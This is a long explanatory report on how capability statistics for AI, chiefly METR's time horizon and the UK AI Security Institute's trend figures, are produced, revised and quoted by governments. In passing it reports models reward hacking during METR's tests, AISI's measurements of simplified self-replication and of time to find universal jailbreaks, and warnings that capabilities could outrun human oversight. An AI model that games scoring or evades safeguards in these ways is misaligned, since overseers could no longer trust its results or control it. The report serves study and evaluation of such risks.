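# How statistics on dangerous AI capabilities come to be officially accepted without a binding agreement

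## What it means for a government to accept a number

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, read to a committee of MPs from a letter that the directors of the AI Security Institute had written to him the day before. The institute, founded in 2023, is the government body that tests advanced AI models. Its directors said they were highly uncertain but believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Burnham wants the G20 governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out. He and the directors gave their warning although no treaty specifies which AI abilities to measure, how to measure them, or who may do so.

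Much of what governments now say about AI risk depends indirectly on published figures for what AI systems can do. Companies, nonprofit organisations and government institutes produce these figures, usually with no legal duty to publish them and no outside rule on method. Some later appear in ministers' letters, official assessments and, in the European Union, law.

### Making a capability statistic

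A capability statistic is a published number, or a series of numbers over time, measuring what AI systems can do. It is safety-relevant if it measures an ability that bears on serious harm: cyberattack, weapons development, an AI system acting on its own, or AI speeding up its own development. AISI issued several such statistics in December 2025. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, and the length of some cyber tasks that models could finish without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months.

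To produce a figure like that, evaluators choose a set of tasks, run a model on them, preferably several times because its output varies, and score the attempts. To estimate a rate of progress, they repeat this with models from different dates and fit a curve to the results.

The usual curve is an exponential, x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T), where x₀ is the starting value, t the time elapsed and T the doubling time. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T, and the evaluators estimate its slope, 1/T, from their data points. Modest changes in T have a large effect on growth. If T is eight months, task length grows about 2.8-fold in one year and eightfold in two. If T is four months, it grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two.

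British officials have used different doubling times. By February 2026 AISI's estimate had fallen from eight months to under five, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. In April two ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), and the journalist Tom Quinn reported that they put the doubling time at four months. Newer and stronger models account for at least part of the fall. Changes in the tasks or the test set-up might also account for some of it, and readers cannot separate the two from the headline figure alone.

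### Why the result depends on the test

Much can go wrong in the first step, choosing the tasks. Keller, Steed and Bergman, researchers at the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), point out that people often claim to have measured one thing, such as mathematical reasoning, when their test measured another, such as the number of correct answers to maths problems. Their paper, *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, lists construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept it is meant to measure, among the field's open problems. The tasks behind the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* include simplified AI research and simplified self-replication, meaning an AI system copying itself onto other computers. The simplification is sensible, since few people would want to run the full version. But the score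 then measures performance only on the simplified task, and somebody has to argue separately that it applies to the real one.

Elicitation means using prompts, tools and computing budget to get a model to show its full ability. Changes in elicitation can alter a measured trend. Suppose last year's best model manages one-hour tasks and this year's manages four-hour tasks. That is two doublings in twelve months, so the doubling time, T, is six months. If the evaluators then give this year's model better tools and it manages six-hour tasks, T drops to about 4.6 months, though the model is the same. If they give last year's model the same tools and it manages tasks of an hour and a half, T returns to six months. A trustworthy trend therefore requires equal elicitation at every date, while finding out how dangerous a model could be requires the most elicitation possible today, and one testing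 budget may not cover both.

The reported figure also depends on how results are scored. In the December 2025 figures, models completed hour-long software tasks "more than 40 per cent of the time". The length of task that the same models finish four times in five would almost certainly be shorter than an hour, even when calculated from the same runs. For this reason, METR, a US nonprofit, includes the required success rate in the definition of its time horizon, the best-known series of this type. Keller and colleagues add that some presentations of benchmark results leave out error bars, and that many evaluations have no human baseline.

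A test that AISI reported on 1 December 2026 shows how much the meaning of a result depends on the test conditions. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI asked readers to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for the models' skill, since more effort might have drawn out more, but it is much less clear for an attack on a real company, whose staff might notice the intruder. Because the models beat the test the first time AISI used it, the result also doesn't show how much harder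 a network they could have broken through.

### Four levels of official acceptance

A government can use a figure like these lightly or build a good deal on it. Official acceptance here means any use of a capability statistic by a public body, at one of four levels:

- Quoted: an official cites the figure in support of a point that would stand without it. Kendall and Jarvis gave businesses the four-month doubling time in a letter that urged them to improve their basic cyber security.
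- Relied on: the body's own assessment would be weaker or different without the figure. AISI's directors drew, for their November letter, on data that Anthropic and OpenAI had shared about their own research, according to a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia.
- Adopted: the body makes the figure its own measure and keeps it up to date. AISI's trends report is now a regular publication, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents it as a shared evidence base that will inform policy decisions.
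- Given legal effect: a duty, a power or a penalty begins when the figure passes a set value. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a count of computing work that stands in for ability.

This ordering is original to this report. It ranks numbers by how much official business depends on them, not by their quality. A number can skip levels, since a legislature can write a threshold into law that no agency had tracked.

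The lower levels are hard to tell apart in practice, as Burnham's appearance illustrates. The prime minister's evidence drew on the directors' judgement, which was based partly on the companies' numbers. None of the passages LBC quoted from the letter contains a figure. An MP who wanted to know how much the numbers had influenced that judgement had to read the four-page letter itself.

### Accepting a number and deciding what to do about it

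Two governments can accept the same figure and draw opposite conclusions from it. Burnham wants international guardrails, while President Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Yet the Trump administration's AI Action Plan charges the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, with leading the development of a science of measuring AI models. The two governments disagree about how to respond to AI, which does not require either to dispute how fast models are improving.

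The British government has also kept statistics separate from policy in writing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that the trends report was not intended to make policy recommendations. Governments can also agree on aims without using numbers. Burnham's four proposed guardrails contain no quantities: that people can step in when AI goes wrong, that developers are open about risks, that independent experts can check them, and that the technology stays out of the hands of bad actors.

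In practice, accepting a number and deciding what to do about it are not fully separate. Whoever chooses to count cyberattacks rather than, say, drug discoveries has already decided which ability deserves a minister's attention. And once people know that a number will trigger a policy, those who dislike the policy have a reason to dispute the number. The distinction is still useful, because people often mistake a government's silence about what to do for doubt about the figures.

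### Treaties, laws, voluntary arrangements and convergence

A binding agreement is a commitment between states that international law obliges them to keep. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that the former British minister Darren Jones called in September 2026 for a treaty on the development of superintelligence. The Manchester Compact might well turn out weaker than a treaty. G20 leaders normally issue political declarations, which are not legally binding, and the word "compact" does not settle whether this one will be.

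Binding law works inside one jurisdiction and applies mainly to companies. The EU has such a law, but Britain has no equivalent power over developers. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for access to models among the gaps in British AI policy (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

Where no law compels access, testers rely on voluntary arrangements that either side may leave. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, says CAISI has such arrangements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. According to LBC, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. A government spokesperson responded that AISI continued to collaborate closely with Anthropic. That may be true, but under a voluntary arrangement the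 company still chooses which models to share.

Informal convergence involves even less commitment. Separate governments and experts come to use the same figure or method because it is available and seems good. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many other countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, and Britain planned to publish best practice on evaluating models at the July meeting of the world's AI security institutes, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). An institute that adopted the British method would be converging on it, with no legal obligation to keep using it.

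### Three ideas about why numbers travel

Political scientists and environmental policy researchers studied this problem long before it arose for AI. *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) examines why some scientific advice changes what decision makers do while other advice has no effect. It concludes that advice is more likely to work when its users find it credible, salient and legitimate. Advice is credible if its technical evidence and argument are adequate, salient if it is relevant to the decision, and legitimate if its producers are perceived as unbiased and fair to opposing views and interests. Increasing one of these qualities often reduces another. For example, a developer's own count of how much research its AI does is highly salient but has poor legitimacy, both because nobody else can see inside the company.

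Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for what counts as valid knowledge, and a practical aim. Governments turn to such people when they face an uncertain and technical problem, and if members of one network advise several governments, their policies can converge without a treaty. AI evaluators probably do not fully qualify as an epistemic community. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Shared standards of validity are more developed for cyber tasks, where a break-in either succeeds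 or fails.

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, 2000) explains when states choose to make a treaty. It places international arrangements on three scales: how far they oblige states, how precise they are, and how far they delegate interpretation and enforcement to a third party. Hard law is high on all three, and soft law falls short on at least one. States gain from hard law when they need to believe each other's promises, especially where cheating is advantageous and hard to detect. They prefer soft law when a binding text would take away too much of their sovereignty, or when they cannot foresee how a rule will work out. Both sets of reasons apply to AI measurement. The doubling time that British officials cite fell from eight months to four between one December and the following April, which is a strong reason not to fix a figure in a treaty.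 But the gains from hiding a capability could be large, which is the classic reason to want a treaty.

### The questions for each case

Haas's argument suggests first asking who measured any number that a government accepts, and whether that body shares its standards of validity with the officials who use its work. For AI, who controlled the data is a separate question, because an outside tester usually borrows the developer's model. According to Inc. Russia's summary of their letter, AISI's directors warned in November that companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before release, and may never release some of them, so officials could learn of new capabilities late.

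A number's credibility depends on who could check it, and so does any delegation of the kind that Abbott and Snidal describe. Keller and colleagues complain that evaluation reports often omit details that readers need to assess their validity. But if evaluators disclose everything, including their tasks, the tasks can end up in the training data of later models, and the test stops measuring what it did. Cotra argues, more fundamentally, that talk of outside verification is premature because companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute.

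Corrected errors can be hard to identify, because an estimate may also change when newer models are better, and the two kinds of change look alike in a headline. There may also be less time to make corrections. The AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in its *Technical primer* on how AI is being used to build AI that if automated research speeds up AI development, progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities. AISI considers the extent and speed of that automation uncertain, and sees reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

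The last consideration is what depended on the result, which is salience from the point of view of the companies whose systems were measured. A company that owes nothing on a figure has little reason either to distort it or to open its records to a checker. If a duty applies above some threshold, the company gains a motive to come in just below it. An outside check is then most needed, and the company has the most reason to resist one.

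## METR's time horizon, a nonprofit's figure that governments quote

METR's time horizon may be the most repeated of all capability statistics, though no law requires anyone to produce it. METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR's chart has become an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, and that AI companies have competed for the highest score. METR publishes a horizon for each model it tests and a doubling time for the series. It has revised some horizons up or down by more than half without any change in the model. The doubling time is statistically more robust, but people disagree about whether it applies to tasks unlike METR's own.

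### From human working time to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR first hires contractors to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the answer. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a task in which the programmer must match payments that arrive from different time zones in different currencies, without processing any payment twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and the average human time was 23 hours 37 minutes, according to METR's data.

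*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page for the series, says that the contractors average about five years of relevant experience and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Where several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than an ordinary average does. For times of two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. Some tasks, including most of the longest, have no reliable human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took to complete the task during quality checks.

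Next, METR gives the tasks to a model running in a scaffold, which is software that supplies the model with tools and returns the results so that it can work in many steps. Staff adjust the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, then run the model six times on each task in the main set. They also review runs that look like reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the work.

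METR now has a success rate for every task, and it fits a logistic curve to them:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, p(t) is the predicted chance that the model succeeds, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is h, because when t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the exponent as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

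A two-hour horizon is a measure of task difficulty, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for two hours. On the tasks it completes, a model is typically several times faster than a person.

### Why the 80 per cent horizon is so much shorter

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is an example. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original estimates as 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 per cent success and 25 minutes for 80 per cent. The first is 5.5 times the second, or about 2.45 doublings.

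An 80 per cent chance means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. GPT-5 goes from even odds to four to one over 2.45 halvings of task length, so β is 1.39 divided by 2.45, or about 0.565. Each halving improves its odds of success by a modest factor of e^0.565, or 1.76. On the same curve, GPT-5 should complete about 66 per cent of one-hour tasks and about 26 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

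The gap can be much wider. In February 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at 14 hours 30 minutes for a 50 per cent success rate and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80 per cent, a ratio of almost 14. An official who asks what a business could safely hand over to that model should use the 80 per cent figure, and probably an even shorter one.

Even the 80 per cent figure is less informative than it looks, because METR doesn't measure it separately. Both horizons come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, h and β. One of the paper's main authors, replying to critics on METR's site, notes that a model that improves only on very long tasks can get a shorter 80 per cent horizon, because those gains flatten the whole curve. He calls the 80 per cent figure an afterthought. The GPT-5 curve gives a 99 per cent horizon of about half a minute, but nobody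 should believe that number either. He estimates that measuring a real 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, with almost no faulty tasks among them.

METR found that GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50 per cent horizon therefore does not mean that a model has an even chance on each task of that length, and running the model again would help only with the tasks where its results were mixed.

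### What the doubling time does to a forecast

METR fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of successive leading models by release date, which gives a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months. METR (2026) later published three estimates at once, which differ in how far back the fit goes. By November 2026 the doubling time was reportedly 3.6 months, a figure that *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes from an article in The Information.

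| Doubling time | Basis | 16 hours becomes, after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models from 2019 to early 2025 (Kwa and colleagues) | about 52 hours |
| 196 days | Models since 2019 (METR, January 2026) | about 58 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 (METR, January 2026) | about 110 hours |
| 3.6 months | Update of November 2026 (Faisal) | about 161 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 (METR, January 2026) | about 275 hours |

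METR counts 167 working hours as a month. A 16-hour time horizon would grow to that length in about a year if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in about two years if it doubled every seven months.

A minister who quoted a doubling time of 196 days and one who quoted 89 days would both be reporting METR accurately, although the second would be describing several times as much growth over a year. Each row also has statistical error. METR's confidence interval for the trend since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. Over a year, a 16-hour time horizon would grow to 170 hours at the fast end of that interval and 77 hours at the slow end.

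### Revisions since March 2025

METR has revised the series often, so any quotation of it needs a date. The first version used about 170 tasks. The March 2025 paper estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, at around 50 minutes, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

Time Horizon 1.1 followed in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or models could easily cheat on them. The new total was 228. The number of tasks that METR estimated would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31.

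METR retested 14 of its 33 models on its new task suite. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, a gain of 55 per cent, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most new values lay within the old confidence intervals, which for GPT-5 had run from 68 to 281 minutes. But the values fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend line steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR said that the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considered the new suite better, but accepted that it was now measuring a slightly different quantity.

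METR also replaced its own test software with Inspect, a framework that AISI built. It reran five models on the old tasks to measure the effect of the switch. The time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell from 94 to 78 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR attributes most of the overall revision to the change of tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small share to the software.

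On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the coefficients of a fit small. Too heavy a penalty makes the logistic curve too flat. For a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses the 50 per cent line at a longer task length, so this kind of error affects the strongest models most. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 hours 30 minutes in February and 12 hours by the start of April, when Lee (2026) checked it for *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the original paper, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

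The interval is so wide because METR can find a model's limit only by seeing which tasks it fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there was little evidence of where its ability ran out. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it noted on the page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

METR published its next revision on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite now includes tasks that METR expects would take people far longer than the original ones, and Faisal reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. METR also added work that calls for judgement. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored them and considered none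 useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In another exercise, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

Training methods explain some of this difference. Developers have made large gains through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. It works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and less well where success is hard to define or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. The time horizon on checkable tasks could therefore double every 3.6 months while the judgement that AI research also needs improves much more slowly.

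### How much depends on the human testers

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He writes that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. Kwa and colleagues themselves support the first criticism by listing five systematic differences between their tasks and real work. For instance, their tasks never require a model to deal with other agents, and few of them penalize mistakes.

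METR concedes most of this. It says its human times resemble what a new hire or freelancer would need, and that someone who already knew the project would be faster. It has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automated test does. METR and Witkin disagree about what is still valid given these concessions, and METR thinks the rate of improvement is.

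It makes statistical sense to treat the rate separately. If METR's testers were slow and every human time in the suite were twice what it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long as it should be. The doubling time would not change, because all the points on the chart would move by the same factor. The main author replying on METR's site says that adding random errors to the human times also had minimal impact on the results.

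ErnestScribbler (2026), an outsider, later reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The same analysis by ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. METR averages only the times of people who finished a task, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if someone gives up after ten hours, the task would probably take them longer than that, so leaving the attempt out makes the task look shorter than it is. The small human sample, which Witkin treats as a reason to discount the chart, therefore has at least one flaw that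 makes models look weaker than they are.

An error that grows with task length matters most, because newer models' scores depend on longer tasks. The METR author expects even such an error to change the doubling time little, since the longest tasks take people roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. But he says his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks lack human completion times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, which would make long tasks look too short. He could not check this without more data, which he asked METR to provide.

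The tasks themselves are another weakness. *How to game the METR plot* argues that, when it was published, only 14 tasks determined the result in the length range that mattered for leading models, most of them cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises. Companies train hard on those skills, at least for commercial reasons, and one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a horizon. The METR author has a similar worry. He writes that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so a benchmark that doesn't overstate models' abilities has to be more realistic than what the companies train on, which makes it hard to build.

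On the evidence so far, Witkin is largely right about the absolute numbers. His objections cast much less doubt on the doubling time, at least as a description of how fast models improve on tasks like METR's.

### Work inside the companies

The technology writer Ramez Naam also disputes the doubling time in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data that Google and OpenAI have published on how often AI completes real research work in-house. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour. Estimates on METR's scale are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

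Some of that gap comes from the way Naam makes the comparison. He extrapolates the long estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, by assuming that task length doubles with every five points. If the score were off by five points, or the rule failed for the newest models, the answer would change by a factor of two. The human times also differ. Naam notes that an expert in a field might be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. If the full factor of ten applied, a gap of three to four times would remain.

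A constant gap would also matter less than it seems. A factor of thirty-three is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would lag the benchmark by about a year and a half. Naam recognises this, so he puts more weight on his other finding, that OpenAI's internal 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continues, the lag will keep growing.

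The choice of success rate may explain a good part of the disagreement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. In a very rough fit of METR's formula to those four numbers, the 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to over two hours, while the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two data points for each month are weak evidence, but they suggest that models could be getting better at long tasks quite quickly without becoming much more dependable on short ones. In that case, an official who quotes the 50 per cent trend and a sceptic who quotes the 80 per cent trend could both be right.

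METR has long warned against reading its figures as forecasts of automation. Its follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. Horizons for vision-based computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. This is some evidence that the growth rate carries over across kinds of task, but it comes from benchmarks, which are the subject of Naam's complaint.

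### Minutes as a unit of ability

Even if METR's tasks were perfectly realistic, the time horizon would not measure ability the way metres measure length, because nobody has found a unit of ability for which twice the number means twice the amount. A model with a four-hour horizon isn't twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon in any sense that can be checked independently.

Steady improvement in a model series' odds of success becomes exponential growth in METR's time horizon because the formula uses the logarithm of human time. Suppose that the odds of success on every task go up by the same factor each month. In the formula, the logarithm of the odds is β · (log₂ h − log₂ t). If that rises by a fixed amount each month while β stays the same, log₂ h also rises by a fixed amount, so the horizon h grows exponentially. Many other tests would produce an exponential in the same way if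 human times on their questions ranged from seconds to days. A straight line on METR's chart could therefore reflect either explosive or ordinary growth in ability, depending on how ability is defined.

METR's series and Epoch's index both appear to speed up in 2024. People cite this agreement as evidence that the speed-up is real, but the evidence is weaker because both measures rest on benchmark scores and may share a distortion.

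METR defends the time horizon on practical grounds. Its main author describes it as a way to turn benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people, which doesn't require a true unit. He also mentions a good argument that an AI as generally capable as a human would have an infinite horizon. If so, the horizon reaches infinity while ability is still finite, and its growth must at some point accelerate because of the scale itself. Long before then, the minutes become hard to interpret. Most human projects that take months involve working with other people, but the test suites he was describing had no tasks with any back-and-forth with a person, so he sees no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean.

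The objection matters more when a government says "AI is becoming twice as powerful every four months" than when it says "models now complete tasks that take a skilled person a day." Only the second claim can be tested, but the first is easier to put in a speech.

### METR's independence and access

METR began in 2023 as a spin-off from another AI safety nonprofit. The Indian Express reports that its money comes mainly from private philanthropy, including the Audacious Project. It takes no payment from the major AI companies but accepts free computing credits from them in return for helping to test their models.

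The credits are valuable because six runs on each of 228 tasks come to nearly 1,400 runs per model. But once a model is on sale, the company has limited leverage, because METR could in principle buy access like any other customer. METR says it publishes a horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. It also asks readers not to treat the series as a complete record. In mid-2026 the page had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. A trend line through the best models can include only those that METR had the staff to test.

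METR needs a company's consent to assess its unreleased models. For its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic and tested the model over ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then signed off on the final text. METR printed these terms at the top, which is better practice than omitting them, but readers still can't tell what Anthropic changed, if anything.

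Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics have questioned whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation. The criticism grew sharper in November 2026, when METR published a study of Anthropic's research speed from which the company had removed the most important evidence. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. METR would then see far more, but it would also have more to lose if Anthropic withdrew its consent.

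According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it has helped AI companies develop their safety policies, and its staff contributed to two proposed disclosure norms. STREAM covers what companies should reveal about their evaluations, starting with those for chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluators, which means METR helped write a standard for organisations like itself. This may be unavoidable for now, because few others have the experience to write one, but a government that wants independent evidence should know about it.

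The time horizon is fairly open to checking, by the standards of AI statistics. METR publishes its analysis code and its data on individual runs, so ErnestScribbler could redo the calculations without asking permission. But METR keeps most of the tasks private, so outsiders have only the published examples for judging whether the tasks are fair and the scoring is correct.

### How far official acceptance goes

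METR's work reaches governments partly through the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calls the chart a key reference for the report. When Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced the report's first update in 2025, they wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the length of software tasks the best systems could complete with 50 per cent reliability had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August.

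The experts credit "one study", and the second value fits METR's original figure for GPT-5. Of the four levels of acceptance, this falls somewhere between quoting and relying. They use the number as their evidence that AI systems can handle longer tasks, so their claim would be weaker without it. The 30 countries back the report as a whole, but that doesn't commit any of them to METR's method.

Governments quoted METR's estimate for GPT-5 without its error bars, which ran from just over one hour to nearly five. METR revised the estimate in January to more than three and a half hours, so an official who repeated "over two hours" that February was quoting a figure METR had already replaced. In 2025, Marcus complained that METR's own publicity had also dropped the technical paper's careful qualifications.

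In Britain the relationship is less direct. AISI's cyber figures have the same form as METR's, and METR now runs its tests on the institute's software. The two have informally converged on a method, with influence in both directions, which makes their numbers easy to confuse. The four-month doubling time that Kendall and Jarvis gave businesses in April 2026 was about cyber capability, but Newsroom America also attributes a four-month doubling to METR's original chart. A reader who sees both might take them for the same finding, though the tasks differ, or for independent confirmations of it, though the methods overlap.

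If a legislature wrote a time horizon into law, METR's revisions could change which models the law covered. Suppose a statute had imposed duties on any model with a 50 per cent horizon above three hours. GPT-5 would have been exempt in December 2025, when its horizon was estimated at 138 minutes, but covered by the end of January, because METR had changed its tasks and the estimate had risen to 214 minutes.

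## The British AI Security Institute and other government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) produces figures much like METR's from inside a government department. Ministers don't have to decide whether to trust an outsider, so the government accepts the figures almost automatically. People outside government are less able to check them, because AISI keeps many of its tests private. Like METR, AISI can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees.

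### A testing team inside the state

Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute on 2 November 2023, as the first AI Safety Summit ended. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building the first team in a G7 government that could evaluate frontier models, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute was to test models before and after release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed it, and Britain agreed to work with the United States and Singapore on testing.

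The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because those require very sensitive knowledge. This is persuasive for weapons, since someone judging whether a chatbot's advice would help to make a nerve agent has to know which steps are hard, and states restrict that knowledge. It is less persuasive for cyberattacks, which METR's task suite also covers. Ministers also hoped that a body of evidence would help to establish international governance, so they expected measurement to come before agreement.

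By May 2024 the AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had released Inspect, the test software that METR later adopted. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he described its staff as scientists, not politicians, and said they would not decide what counts as bias. But the institute was not fully separate from politics. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser when it published its first trends report. She therefore helped run the body that produced the figures while advising on what to do about them.

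For its first two years, AISI published progress reports, technical posts and some test results. It kept its analysis of trends across models inside government until 18 December 2025.

### Two years of tests in one report

The first Frontier AI Trends Report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 systems by then, and for most series it ran each task ten times per model. Many of the report's charts plot the best result to date, so the line never falls, even when newer models do worse.

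| Series | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks | Four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert | First success on any expert-level task in 2025 |
| Biology and chemistry | More than 280 open-ended questions in each subject; experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry | Best models up to 60% above the experts |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Questions about experiments that have gone wrong; experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry | Best models almost 90% above the experts |
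| Self-replication | 11 simplified tasks, such as buying computing power or passing an identity check | Under 5% success in early 2023, over 60% by summer 2025 |
| Safeguards | Specialists look for a universal jailbreak, a way past a model's refusals that works for many harmful requests | 10 minutes for one model, over 7 hours for another released six months later |

A model that scores 60 per cent higher than the biologists' 38 per cent gets about 61 per cent of the marks, well ahead of the experts but far from a perfect score. The self-replication figure is an average over separate tasks, while a real attempt would need a whole chain of them to succeed undetected. Models did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto other machines and stay there, and AISI thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed.

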